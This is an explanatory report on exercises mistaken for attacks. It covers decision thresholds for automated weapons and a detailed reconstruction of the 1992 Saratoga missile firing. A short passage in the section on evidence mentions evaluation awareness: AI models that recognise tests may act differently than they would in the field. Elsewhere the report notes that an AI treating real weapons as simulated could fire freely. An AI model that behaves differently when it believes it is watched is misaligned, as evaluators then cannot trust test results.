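# When automated weapons and robots mistake an exercise for a real attack

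## What it means to mistake an exercise for an attack

On 2 October 1992, during a NATO exercise in the Mediterranean, officers aboard the American aircraft carrier USS Saratoga ordered a simulated missile attack, and the crew at the launcher fired two real missiles into an allied Turkish warship, killing five of its sailors. According to the Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Missile Firing Mishap*, which draws on the US Navy's court of inquiry, some of the crew thought they were rehearsing, while others thought the threat was real.

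An exercise, or drill, is a planned rehearsal in which people or software simulate attacks and nobody intends harm. Mistaking an exercise for an attack means acting as if the simulated attack were real. People can make this mistake, and so can automated weapons, which perform some of the steps from detection to firing without a person. In principle, an armed guard robot could also make it when it meets an actor playing an intruder.

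The error is hard to design out because good exercises are meant to resemble attacks. Trainers want the radar picture and the urgency to match those of a real attack, and every gain in realism removes a cue that participants could have used to tell the two apart. The threat's appearance is therefore weak evidence. A crew or a machine needs context verification, which means checking by some other means whether the situation is an exercise or real.

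### From detection to firing

An engagement is the use of a weapon against a chosen target. Armed forces divide it into steps with varying names, but a workable sequence is detect, track, classify, identify, decide, fire. The information that "this is an exercise" can enter at several of these steps and can be lost between them.

Detection starts with a sensor return such as a radar echo. In a drill, the echo may come from a friendly aircraft playing the attacker, or software may insert a simulated echo into the data. Simulated data can carry an exercise marker, a label that identifies it as part of a test or exercise, but a real aircraft's echo has no such label, even in a drill.

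The system builds a track, a running record of one detected object, from repeated sensor returns. A simulated track may look the same on a screen, but there is no real object behind it. The risk is that the marker identifying the track as simulated gets lost when one computer passes the track to another. A receiving system whose message format has no place for the marker would show an ordinary track.

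Classification sorts the object by type, such as aircraft, missile or ship. It gives almost no help in telling an exercise from an attack, because a fighter on a mock bombing run is correctly classified as a fighter on a bombing run.

Identification establishes who an object belongs to. One aid is identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a friendly craft answers an electronic query with a coded reply. During an exercise, however, allied ships play the enemy, and the other side correctly calls them hostile. That label becomes dangerous when it reaches someone who does not know about the exercise.

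Context ought to count most when someone decides whether to fire. That person has to weigh the track against the orders in force and the prior probability of an attack, which is how likely an attack seemed before the latest sensor evidence arrived. A crew that knows an exercise began at midnight has good reason to think an attack unlikely. Crews learn of exercises through briefings and schedules, or through the word "exercise" spoken before an order, and all of these depend on somebody remembering to include everyone who might shoot. In April 2002 an American pilot over Afghanistan dropped a bomb near Canadian troops who were apparently practising with live ammunition, killing four of them. *The long, unfortunate history of friendly fire accidents in U.S. conflicts* (Benac, 2014) reports that the pilot took their gunfire for a Taliban attack and said that superiors had never mentioned the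 exercise.

An interlock can keep a launcher from firing during an exercise even if the crew is convinced that it is at war. It is a device that makes an action physically or electrically impossible until a condition is met. A setting that the crew can change gives weaker protection, because a crew that mistakes the exercise for an attack may change the setting before firing.

### Two ways to be wrong

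The situation may be an exercise or real, and the person or machine may take it for either. ("Belief", for a machine, is shorthand for the label, mode setting or estimate on which it acts.)

| | Belief: exercise | Belief: real |
|---|---|---|
| **Situation: exercise** | The rehearsal runs and nobody fires a live weapon at a participant | False alarm: a live weapon hits participants, allies or bystanders |
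| **Situation: real** | Missed attack: the defenders hold their fire or respond too late, and the attacker gets through | The defence responds, though it may still choose the wrong target |

An automated weapon can raise a false alarm by treating something harmless as an attack, or miss a real attack by treating it as harmless. False alarms are more shocking because the victims are people the weapon was there to protect. But mistaking a real attack for a test is just as dangerous, since a ship's defences will not stop an incoming missile that they dismiss as training data. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs such weapons in the United States, covers both errors in its definition of failure. It calls for designers to reduce unintended engagements to an acceptable level while the weapon still does its job, and adds that a weapon that never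 engages anything does not meet this aim.

The lower left cell holds another hazard. Anyone who believes that a situation is a test may also believe that the weapon is harmless, and may use it freely. An AI system connected to live launchers would have no reason to withhold a shot if it assumed that they belonged to a simulator. Whether the threat is real and whether the weapon is real are separate questions. The Saratoga's officers correctly believed that the threat was simulated, but they were wrong about the state of their own missiles.

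### Four kinds of event

Accounts of machines that hurt their own side often group together events with quite different causes. When a shooter mistakes a drill for an attack, as on the Saratoga, the object is really there, but the shooter wrongly thinks that a fight has started.

When operators mistake test data for a warning, the object they think they have detected does not exist. In November 1979, a simulated attack appeared as a real Soviet missile launch on screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command. Nobody fired anything, and the danger was in what the people who read the warning might have done next.

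In a live-fire exercise, crews fire real ammunition at practice targets. Everyone involved knows it is an exercise and expects shooting, so an accident usually means that the weapon fired at the wrong thing or that a part broke. Even a perfect ability to tell exercises from attacks would not have prevented the 1996 accident in which an automatic gun on the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri shot down an American aircraft instead of the target it was towing.

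Another case is friendly fire in war, where the shooter knows the fighting is real but mistakes a friend's aircraft or vehicle for an enemy's. In March 2026, early in the war between the United States and Iran, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15E fighters (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*).

That last event is usually called friendly fire, which means fire that hits one's own or allied forces because the shooter took them for the enemy or hit them by mistake. On 6 December 2026, two days after an American aircraft brought down an American F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz, the Pentagon said it would replace the term with "incorrect targeting". Its spokesman gave accuracy as the reason. In *Pentagon Drops Term ‘Friendly Fire’ After US Fighter Jet Goes Down*, Frank (2026) thought it unclear whether the change reflected precision or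 a new way of framing such accidents. The new phrase seems vaguer, since it could also describe bombing the wrong enemy building. This report continues to use "friendly fire".

Sorting events this way matters mainly because the remedies differ. A marker on simulated data might have stopped the NORAD alarm, but it would not have helped the F-15Es, whose tracks were real. IFF might help an aircraft over Kuwait, but it can't stop a gun from following the wrong echo on a practice range. Official categories blur these distinctions. The Department of Defense defines an "unintended engagement" as force used against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. That covers the Saratoga, the Yūgiri and the F-15Es, but not the NORAD alarm, in which nobody used force. The directive's open-ended list of causes of failure includes human error, coding errors, jamming and decoys,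 but not exercises or test data.

Some cases fit more than one category. The pilot who bombed the Canadians in 2002 was flying in a real war, outside the exercise, and saw real gunfire. Benac reasonably classifies the case as friendly fire, but the pilot's mistake was failing to recognize that the shooting was practice.

### Degrees of automation

The word "automated" doesn't specify which steps a weapon performs itself. The crew of an American Patriot air defence battery can set identification to automatic or manual and, separately, engagement to automatic or semi-automatic. John Hawley, a psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, wrote for the think tank CNAS (2017) that the semi-automatic mode was only slightly more automated than the previous system and still kept the operator very much in the loop, while the automatic mode was a much bigger step.

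The Pentagon directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected, though the machine may find, track, identify and rank them and time the shot. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further intervention. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon does the same while a person watches and can stop it. Academic writers use the terms human "in the loop" and "on the loop", which Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly matches to the semi-autonomous and operator-supervised categories. These definitions may change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*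 (2026), but no new version appears to have become public by early December.

A weapon's category depends on more than its hardware. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can carry out a whole mission by itself. The company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator in the field still made the final decision on whether to attack. An order could presumably change that practice without any change to the drone.

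When an exercise is mistaken for an attack, much depends on what the weapon does if its operator does nothing. Under firing by consent, which military writers also call management by consent, the weapon waits for approval. Under firing unless vetoed, or management by exception, it shoots unless a person stops it. If a machine has taken a drill for an attack and its operator knows about the drill, the consent rule lets the operator prevent the shot by doing nothing. Under the veto rule, the operator has to notice the error and act before the weapon fires, perhaps within seconds. The veto rule is safer when the attack is real and the operator thinks it is a drill, because the weapon can still defend the ship without the operator's approval.

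Consent also protects less than it seems to if the person giving it relies on the machine's judgement. *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, from the NATO-linked air power centre JAPCC, describes operators who supervise with as little mental effort as they can and assume that the automation analyses better than they do, a habit called automation bias. The paper favours consent as a partial remedy because it keeps the operator active, except when there is almost no time to respond. Automatic modes are most attractive in those situations. The Pentagon directive exempts operator-supervised weapons from its senior review when they defend crewed ships and staffed bases against time-critical or saturation attacks, provided that they target objects and not people.

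### Where the evidence comes from

Most evidence about these errors comes from partly automated weapons with people somewhere in the firing chain. On the Saratoga, for example, a person pushed the button. Applying these cases to machines that select their own targets requires further inference, more for some causes than for others. A missing data label is a fairly close counterpart to a missing briefing, but machines have no counterpart to a sailor's sleepiness.

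Accident inquiries give the most detail. Investigators can question witnesses and reconstruct who said what, minute by minute, and they can often explain a single case convincingly, but they cannot tell how common such cases are. The Saratoga inquiry found that officers had approved an order without understanding that it armed the missiles. Nobody knows how many other crews misused the same words without launching a missile. The Naval Safety Command writes that near misses from the same problems continue, but gives no count.

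War records cover many more events, but they don't give the total number of encounters needed to calculate an error rate. By Benac's figures, friendly fire killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in combat in the 1991 Gulf War, or nearly a quarter. That share of deaths doesn't measure how often crews fired at a friend and missed, or how often they correctly held their fire. It also changes with things unrelated to the shooters' accuracy. If other causes had killed twice as many Americans (226 instead of 113), the same 35 deaths would have been about 13 percent of the total.

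Laboratory tests let researchers measure an error rate, because they can present an AI model with the same scenario hundreds of times, change one detail and count the errors. The tests leave out the real weapon and the noise and fear around it. It is also difficult to test whether a model can tell a test from reality, because the experiment is itself a test. Some models show evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise that someone is testing them. Such a model may hold its fire because it recognises the experiment, a reason it would not have in the field.

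## Deciding to fire when a threat may be simulated

Whether a weapon should fire depends on how likely the attack is to be real and how bad each kind of mistake would be, so even a perfectly measured error rate is not enough to decide. Decision theory combines the probability and the harms in a short formula, which helps explain how an exercise can lead a machine to the wrong decision even when its sensors and software work as designed.

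### The firing threshold

Let p be the probability that an attack is real, given all the evidence so far. Let C_wrong be the cost of hitting a friend and C_miss the cost of a missed attack, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. A crew that fires is wrong with probability 1 − p, so firing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_wrong. Holding fire has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Firing is cheaper when (1 − p) × C_wrong is less than p × C_miss, which rearranges to

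p > C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_miss)

If hitting a friend is a loss of 10 and missing an attack is a loss of 30, the threshold for firing is a 10/40, or 0.25, probability that the attack is real. Only the ratio matters, so losses of 1 and 3 would give the same threshold.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a more general version of this rule for software that sorts things into two classes. Under the rule, the best action may be the one that suits the less likely explanation. A bank can sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. Similarly, a ship with a threshold of 0.25 should fire at an object that has a 30 percent chance of being an attacker, even though most such objects will be harmless.

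The threshold for firing depends on how bad each kind of error is judged to be. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, note that a weapon's designers and its operators may value the outcomes differently. A designer who mostly fears losing the ship might give a weight of 10 to firing at a simulated threat and 90 to not firing at a real one, so the weapon should fire once the probability of a real attack reaches 0.10. An operator who thinks the two errors equally bad would wait for 0.50. For any track with a probability between those values, the designer would want to fire and the operator would want to wait, even if both had read the radar correctly.

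### A machine with only two explanations

Bayes' rule gives p, the probability of an attack. In its simplest form, it multiplies the prior odds of an attack by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence would be in an attack than otherwise.

Suppose a ship's defence computer has two categories, "harmless traffic" and "attack". Before the radar picks anything up, the odds of an attack are 1 to 20. The radar then detects a low, fast track heading for the ship, which is 100 times more likely if there is an attack than if there is only harmless traffic. The odds become 100 to 20, or 5 to 1, so the probability of an attack is 5/6, or about 0.83. This is above the firing threshold of 0.25, so the computer fires.

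The prior odds matter as much as the radar evidence. If they had been 1 to 100,000, the same track would have had only a 0.001 probability of being a real threat. Ignoring the prior odds is the base-rate fallacy. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues that the fallacy persists in network intrusion detection software, more than twenty years after a well-known paper warned of it, because people still don't grasp how low a false alarm rate has to be.

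Now suppose the ship is in an exercise. Friendly aircraft play the attackers and fly just as real ones would, so the sensor evidence is identical. For each real attack there are 999 simulated attacks and, as before, 20 harmless tracks. Weighting each group by how well it fits the evidence gives 100 for the real attack, 99,900 for the simulated attacks and 20 for harmless traffic. The probability that the attack is real is 100 divided by 100,020, or about 0.001, so the machine should hold its fire.

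A machine that can classify what it detects only as ordinary traffic or an attack can't conclude that it is seeing an exercise. It still puts the probability of an attack at 0.83, because the evidence counts against ordinary traffic and attack is the only other category. A technician who checked the machine would find no fault in the radar or the arithmetic.

*Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) describes the automatic mode of the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships, as safe because only man-made offensive weapons could meet its criteria for firing. That may be a good reason not to worry about gulls or airliners, but it is much less reassuring when friendly forces are deliberately imitating an attack. The better they imitate one, the more of the criteria they meet.

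The Mars Polar Lander seems to have been lost to a similar omission. According to *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011), the lander's legs produced spurious signals when they unfolded during the descent. The programmers had been told that such signals would indicate touchdown, so the software shut down the engines too early. The legs and the software both worked correctly, but the software had no way to represent "legs unfolding" as a cause of the signals.

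People can sometimes think of an explanation that is not on their screens. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought it absurd that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, so he reported a malfunction. He was right, as the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for launches. CNAS's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* argues that an autonomous system in his place would have done whatever it was programmed to do. Petrov's case did not involve an exercise, though, and one correct guess is little evidence of how often officers guess correctly.

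Designers can provide a label for simulated threats in advance. An American military standard for display symbols, *MIL-STD-1477C(MI)*, includes a "Faker" sign, a dashed line that operators see above a track's usual hostile, unknown or friendly symbol when the track is simulated. A track can therefore be marked as both "hostile" and "simulated", as an exercise requires, but a person or system still has to determine when to add the dashed line.

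### Why a good marker may not stop the shot

Suppose the software has a third category, "exercise", and exercise staff attach a marker to the tracks of the aircraft playing the enemy. The marker is missing from 1 in 1,000 of these tracks, and an enemy manages to forge it in 1 in 100 real attacks. The numbers for a million apparent attacks, leaving out harmless traffic, are as follows.

| | Real attacks | Exercise tracks | Probability that the attack is real |
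|---|---|---|---|
| **Marked** | 10 | 998,001 | 0.00001 |
| **Unmarked** | 990 | 999 | 0.50 |
| **All** | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.001 |

The machine holds its fire at marked tracks, as it should. An unmarked track is about as likely to be real as not, and 0.50 is twice the threshold, so the machine fires. (Counting harmless traffic, which has no marker either, lowers the figure to 0.45 and changes nothing.)

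When a track has no marker, the chance that it is a real attack is no better than even, although markers fail only 1 time in 1,000. A real attack is 990 times more likely than a simulated one to lack a marker, but simulated attacks outnumber real ones by 999 to 1, so the two figures almost cancel out. The machine fires if the chance of a real attack is at least one in four, because its designers decided that missing an attack is three times as bad as hitting a friend.

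Adding the marker also makes the machine more dangerous to friendly aircraft in the exercise. Without it, every apparent attack has a 0.001 probability of being real, so the machine never fires and misses all 1,000 real attacks, for a total penalty of 30,000. With the marker, it misses only 10 real attacks but fires at 999 friendly aircraft, for a total penalty of 10,290. The designers' penalties make this a great success, though the aircrews' families would probably question how those penalties were set.

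A less reliable marker would keep the machine from firing at friendly aircraft. If the marker were missing from 1 in 100 exercise tracks, an unmarked track would have a 9 percent probability of being real, and the machine would hold its fire. It would do so at any failure rate above about 3 in 1,000. Improving the marker to 1 failure in 10,000 would cut the number of friendly aircraft fired at to about 100, but the machine would assign a 91 percent probability to an attack each time it detected an unmarked track. A person supervising the machine would have fewer errors to catch, but each would look more like a real attack.

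### Better sensors, second opinions and time to ask

If simulated and real attacks look the same, a better radar will not help distinguish them, because the likelihood ratio between them is 1 at any resolution.

A better sensor can make a machine more likely to fire on an exercise. Elkan gives a formula for correcting a classifier's estimates when one class is rarer in service than it was in training. The formula works only if each class still looks as it did in training, and an exercise breaks that assumption by adding harmless tracks that look like attacks. Suppose an engineer corrects the two-category machine only for the new ratio of 1,019 harmless tracks to each attack (the 20 ordinary ones plus 999 from the exercise). If the sensor's evidence is 100 times likelier under attack, the machine estimates the probability of a real attack at 0.09 and holds its fire. If the evidence is 10,000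 times likelier, the estimate rises to 0.91 and the machine fires. The correct probability is 0.001 in both cases.

Radio traffic may not help much in telling a simulated attack from a real one, because crews train with the words they use in combat. The Air Land Sea Application Center's *Multiservice Brevity Codes* (2002), an American list of standard code words, gives "fox" as the call for an air-to-air missile launch, whether simulated or actual. "Kill" is an order to fire at a target, but in training a pilot can also use it to report a successful simulated shot.

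A second opinion helps only if it rests on separate evidence. Two independent sensors, each with a likelihood ratio of 100, would together raise odds of 1:20 to 500:1. If the second screen repeats the output of the first radar, the odds stay at 5:1, no matter how many officers check it. Douer and Meyer apply a similar idea to the person in the firing chain. They measure the share of uncertainty about whether the weapon will fire that remains once the machine's classification is known. An operator who always follows the machine scores zero, even with full authority to refuse.

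During an exercise, it may not be enough for the operator and the machine to observe different properties of an object, such as its appearance and its radar signature. A camera and a radar can fail independently, but both will correctly report a fighter flying an attack profile. A useful check has to determine whether the fighter is part of the exercise, for example by comparing its track with a flight schedule or calling the officer in charge. The check also shouldn't depend on the same computer that lost the marker identifying the track as part of the exercise. Copies of one program are especially poor checks on each other. CNAS points out that a whole fleet of autonomous weapons could share one fault, whereas thousands of people are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake.

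These checks take time. Suppose a radio call would settle the question in 60 seconds. If the apparent missile is 90 seconds away, the crew should call before deciding. If it is 40 seconds away, they have to act on the 0.50 estimate they already have. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) treats this as a timing problem, in which an analyst weighs a false alert against a missed one and allows for the lead time a response needs. Douer and Meyer leave time out of their model, so it misses the main difference between firing by consent and firing unless vetoed. If time runs out while the operator is still on the radio, a weapon that needs consent holds fire, while one that fires unless vetoed goes ahead.

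Whom the crew can ask also matters. The Soviet Union had a hotline to Washington in 1983, but as CNAS observes, American officials would have denied a real attack too, so their answer would have been worth very little. Checking is easier during an exercise, because the people who know the truth are on the crew's side and have every reason to tell it.

### An enemy who attacks during the exercise

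An enemy can deceive a machine that has been taught to suspect exercises. The ratio of 999 simulated attacks to 1 real one describes the past, and an enemy who knows about the exercise can choose to attack during it. The enemy could also forge the marker. If every real attack carried it while the machine still assumed that only 1 in 100 did, the machine would let all 1,000 attacks through and go on firing at 999 friendly aircraft. The total loss would be 39,990, more than with no marker at all. An AI model that held its fire because the scene looked like a test would have much the same weakness, since an enemy could try to make a real attack look like a test.

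Military planners have long worried that an exercise could hide a real attack. Some Soviet leaders feared that Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise held soon after Petrov's false alarm, was cover for a surprise attack. They were mistaken, but the fear was not foolish. A defence that relaxed whenever it detected an exercise would give an enemy good reason to disguise an attack as one.

One option is to separate the judgment that a threat is real from permission to fire on it. American code words already do this to some extent. According to the Air Land Sea Application Center, "bandit" means an aircraft identified as an enemy and does not necessarily imply authority to engage it, while "hostile" means an enemy that the crew has clearance to fire on. A machine could similarly keep estimating the chance of a real attack during an exercise and sound an alarm if the estimate rose, but it could not fire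 until someone outside the exercise restored permission. A forged exercise marker might then lower the estimate, but it would not by itself disarm the ship or switch off the alarm.

The separation is incomplete. The code words also include three levels of permission, and even the strictest, "weapons hold", lets a crew fire in self-defence. A crew that mistakes a drill for an attack will believe it is acting in self-defence, so the mistaken belief also gives it permission to fire. The vocabulary is also confusing, and the list includes a warning that "hostile" has different meanings in data links and in the rules of engagement.

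Removing the self-defence exception, or making the launcher physically unable to fire, would close this gap but slow the response to a real attack, perhaps fatally. Separating the system's assessment of whether a threat is real from its permission to fire is still worthwhile, because the system then doesn't disarm in response to a signal that an enemy can forge. But someone must be able to restore permission before a real missile arrives, and that person has to judge whether the threat is real in the time left.

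### Whether organisations can design the error out

The faults discussed so far have all been in a marker. Real exercises also involve tired people, unclear orders and equipment that behaves oddly. Scholars have disagreed since the 1980s about whether good management can keep such combinations safe.

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory of "normal accidents" after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned or can readily understand. In a tightly coupled system, a failure spreads before anyone can step in.

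In CNAS's summary of Perrow's account of Three Mile Island, moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but a valve in their line had been left closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown it was closed. Another valve then stuck open. All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and more than two hours to find the open one.

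Perrow's argument implies that an exercise makes a weapon system harder to understand, because simulated and real threats pass through the same computers, crews and code words. Safeguards add further connections between parts of the system. The marker in the worked example fits this argument rather well, because it was a safety feature, nothing else changed, and a machine that had never fired at friendly forces began to do so.

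The rival school studied organisations that seemed to manage dangerous technology with very few accidents, including air traffic control and American aircraft carriers, and called them high-reliability organisations. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes the political scientist Scott Sagan's summary of the school's belief, that "organizations, properly designed and managed, can compensate for well-known human frailties". The school's members recommend that leaders put safety first, let the people closest to a danger act on it, learn from near misses and provide independent backups. For an exercise, that might mean telling a missile crew about the drill in several separate ways and letting any sailor stop it.

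In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan tested the two theories against formerly classified records of the American nuclear arsenal. The records revealed many close calls, and Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained them better, even though no nuclear weapon had ever gone off by accident, which seemed to favour the optimists. Sagan's abstract of the same title gives three reasons. Extra safety devices often create hidden common-mode failures, in which one cause disables several protections. Tight coupling spreads failures quickly. People inside the organisation have their own interests, which limit what it learns from accidents.

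Near misses are difficult to interpret, however, because each one shows both that something went wrong and that something stopped it. A high-reliability theorist can count the fact that it was stopped as a success. Deciding between the theories would require knowing how often the safeguards faced a serious test, which the archives can't show.

Dulac and colleagues think that both schools are wrong. They argue that the high-reliability researchers chose fairly simple, loosely coupled systems. A carrier in peacetime can delay a landing or send the aircraft elsewhere, so its good record doesn't contradict Perrow. They also note that even the most junior sailor on a carrier may call off a landing, but junior crew can't order one to go ahead. This is a useful model for weapons, since letting anyone stop a shot but few people order one makes false alarms less likely, though it also means more missed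 attacks. The Saratoga was a carrier on a peacetime exercise when it hit the Turkish ship. This suggests that good habits in one part of a ship may not reach another, though it doesn't refute the high-reliability school, which had studied flight decks and not missile crews.

One criticism of Perrow is that he considered only one remedy, adding backups, though he was right that backups add complexity. Engineers can also simplify a system, loosen its connections or remove the hazard. They can prepare for an accident without foreseeing every possible cause, as they do when they give a ship lifeboats.

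*Machine Failing* (2024) faults both schools for starting too late, after the armed forces have the system. It cites a study of military aviation mishaps in which 70 to 90 percent of safety-related decisions were made at the concept stage, when contractors may hear little from the people who will use the software. In 1991, for example, a Patriot battery failed to stop a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia. Its software lost precision when the computer ran for a long time. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a fix, but gave it low priority because they doubted that crews would run the computer that long without restarting it. Software could lack an "exercise" category in the same way, if the people who wrote the requirements never pictured the weapon switched on during a drill.

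For mistaken exercises, the lifeboat argument seems stronger than Perrow's pessimism. People schedule exercises in advance, so a navy can take the live missiles off the launcher without having to predict how word of the exercise will fail to reach a crew. With the losses and marker used above, disarming the ship has the lower expected loss if fewer than about 1 in 3,000 apparent attacks are real. The worked example assumed 1 in 1,000, which is why the machine stayed armed and fired. On a peacetime training range, the true figure is presumably far lower.

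## The Saratoga missile firing of 1992

The USS Saratoga joined the NATO exercise Display Determination 92 with its launchers holding live Sea Sparrows, short-range missiles meant to shoot down aircraft and cruise missiles. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Missile Probe Points to Human Error*, the exercise rules required the crew to leave the Sea Sparrows unused in their canisters.

In a 1996 court order, the American district judge Schlesinger set out the facts that both sides of a later lawsuit agreed on. The exercise divided the NATO ships into two forces. The Brown force, which included the Saratoga, was to land at Saros Bay in Turkey, and the Green force, which included the Turkish destroyer Muavenet, was to stop it. Each had orders to seek out and destroy the other, but only in simulation.

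This phase began at midnight on 2 October 1992, when three Green ships were about three miles off the Saratoga's port side. The officer in charge of the carrier's command centre decided to open the phase with a simulated Sea Sparrow attack on them. The Naval Safety Command puts the start of this plan at about 20:30. *The SARATOGA Incident*, a set of training slides that quotes the court of inquiry, puts the decision at 23:25. The later time fits better with the agreed facts, in which the admiral aboard approved the plan about 25 minutes before the drill. The slides confuse the Brown and Green forces, however, so their details need some caution. In *Aktepe v. United States*, the appeal judge Black (1997) wrote that the ship's captain approved the plan, but the slides say he was unaware of it.

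### From the first call to the impact

Just after 23:30, the tactical action officer, who directs a ship's weapons in combat, phoned a supervisor and asked for the missile crew. The supervisor woke two junior petty officers in the aft missile mount, where they slept because the ship was short of bunks. Because of what the supervisor said, one of them at first thought this was an exercise. But they had never had an unplanned missile drill in the middle of the night, and according to the slides, they had earlier received an order to stand down after a 50-hour exercise.

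At about 23:38 the tactical action officer phoned again and threatened to call an air defence alert over the ship's loudspeakers if the crew didn't hurry. The supervisor woke two more operators, who worked in the command centre, and passed on the warning. One of them, the target acquisition operator, reached his console at 23:45 but had no headset, so he couldn't speak to anyone outside the room. Meanwhile a lieutenant phoned the missile mount and told the two operators there to find surface ships with their radar. He sounded so urgent that they began to think the situation was real.

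By 23:52 the acquisition operator had a headset, and he assigned three ships to the mount as targets. Neither of the mount's two operators, one at the firing console and the other at the radar, knew whose ships they were.

A minute later the acquisition operator asked for permission to "arm and tune" the missiles. A weapons coordinator relayed the request to the tactical action officer, who granted it. At 23:54 the acquisition operator gave the order to the mount. The radar operator asked him, "Is this the real thing?" He replied, "Yes, this is real world," without checking with either officer.

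One of the mount's crew then went to the launcher, set its switches to "arm" and turned its safety plugs to "operate", while jets ran their engines on the deck. At midnight the firing operator assigned seven missiles. At the same moment, according to the slides, the head of the command centre reported by radio that the Saratoga had launched missiles at the three Green ships. The report referred to the exercise's simulated launch, more than four minutes before any real missile left the ship.

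At 00:02 the tactical action officer asked how soon the mount would be ready and was told it needed 45 seconds. The order to fire came a minute later. The firing operator pressed the "firing authorized" button, selected two missiles and announced that he was preparing to fire. After the acquisition operator acknowledged this, the firing operator pushed the button. The missiles launched at 00:04:41 and 00:04:43.

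When the acquisition operator reported the launch, the tactical action officer replied, "What do you mean, birds away?!" and protested that it was an exercise. The Independent's *Human error blamed for US friendly fire tragedy* (1992) said the Sea Sparrow cannot be stopped in flight. The Los Angeles Times reported that the missile had a self-destruct feature to protect friendly ships, but a naval officer told the paper that the Muavenet may have been too close for it to work.

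The missiles struck the Muavenet seventeen seconds after launch, destroying the bridge and killing five sailors, including the captain. In *Lest We Forget*, the Turkish naval writer Yaylali (2009) describes a fire in the compartment that held ammunition for an anti-submarine mortar. The fire could have sunk the ship. The crew threw other ammunition overboard and had the fire under control in ten minutes, but the destroyer never returned to service.

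Counts of the injured differ. The Naval Safety Command reports 13 serious injuries, and Yaylali reports 15 injured. The Pentagon's first-day figure was 14, according to Deseret News' *U.S. ship accidentally fires on Turkish vessel, killing 5* (1992). NAVSEA's *Saratoga CV 60 Final DoI*, a later document from the navy's ship-engineering command, lists 22 wounded and four dead, although Yaylali names five dead. The injury counts may differ partly because some include minor wounds.

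### Two groups with opposite pictures

Early explanations of the accident were mostly guesses. British experts quoted in The Independent suspected a routine computer check at a change of watch, and a retired Turkish officer suggested that someone of Greek or Armenian descent had fired on purpose. By late November, the Los Angeles Times' *Confusion Sparked Attack by Saratoga, Defense Sources Say* and Deseret News had reported a better explanation, that sailors woken for a midnight drill had thought the drill was a real attack.

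That is true of the people at the missile consoles, but it leaves out the officers who told them to shoot. The officers wanted a simulated launch and approved each step towards it, including arming the missiles, believing that nothing would leave the ship. According to the inquiry's report, as quoted in the slides, the two groups worked together for fifteen minutes with "neither group aware of the other's understanding of the engagement". The sailors also waited for the order to fire, whereas the press version suggests that they were frightened and fired on their own initiative. The drill was a mock attack by the Saratoga on other ships, not an attack on the Saratoga.

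The operators mistook the exercise for a real attack because of things the officers said for other reasons. The threat to call an air defence alert was meant to hurry people out of bed, but someone half asleep could easily hear it as news of a raid. When the acquisition operator sat down, nobody told him about the exercise. The tactical action officer told him to "take" the three ships, a term from real engagements, and did not use the word "exercise" or "simulated".

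The order "arm and tune" contributed most to the mistake. The acquisition operator and the crew in the mount had learned in training that this order comes only when someone intends to fire. The tactical action officer and the weapons coordinator didn't know that, and seem to have thought it was one more step in the rehearsal. So when permission came back, the acquisition operator took it as confirmation from two officers that the engagement was real, although neither had meant to confirm anything.

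The radar operator's question was the best chance to uncover the mistake, but the acquisition operator answered "yes." He knew only what the officers had told him about the threat, and he had misunderstood them. His answer sounded like independent confirmation to the crew at the mount, but it repeated the same misunderstanding. The noise of the jets then also seemed consistent with a real attack. Two aircraft took off at 23:50 and 23:56, and the petty officer who went to arm the launcher could hear engines on the deck.

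The Saratoga's recent deployment also made a real engagement easier to imagine. A British defence analyst told The Independent that the ship had been in the Adriatic, ready for attacks by Serbian forces.

The officers had no more reason than the operators to suspect a mistake, because preparations for a real launch sounded like a well-run drill. When the operators asked to arm the missiles and then said they needed 45 seconds, they seemed to be taking the drill seriously.

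### One operator between the mount and the command centre

The ship's communication circuits helped keep the missile crew from learning about the drill. The acquisition operator received orders from within the command centre on a circuit called NET-8 and repeated them to the mount on a separate circuit, 10JP, which the crew heard through a loudspeaker. Nobody in the mount could hear NET-8, and 10JP traffic did not carry over to NET-8. During the firing sequence, the acquisition operator was the only link between the officers who knew about the drill and the crew with the missiles.

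The tactical action officer therefore did not hear the radar operator ask whether this was the real thing. If the question had come over NET-8, the drill would probably have ended there. The mount had a telephone, since the lieutenant had called it at 23:45, but questions normally went through the acquisition operator.

He was badly placed to carry this responsibility. The Saratoga's rules left his console empty during normal watches, although the battle group's orders called for someone to be there. He had just got out of bed, so he had missed the officers' discussion of the exercise, which an operator on duty all evening would have heard. He also spent his first minutes at the console without a headset. According to the slides, he had put the console in training mode to silence a buzzer that kept going off. If so, the console was set for training while the launcher was set for combat, and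 no one could tell from either setting what was going on.

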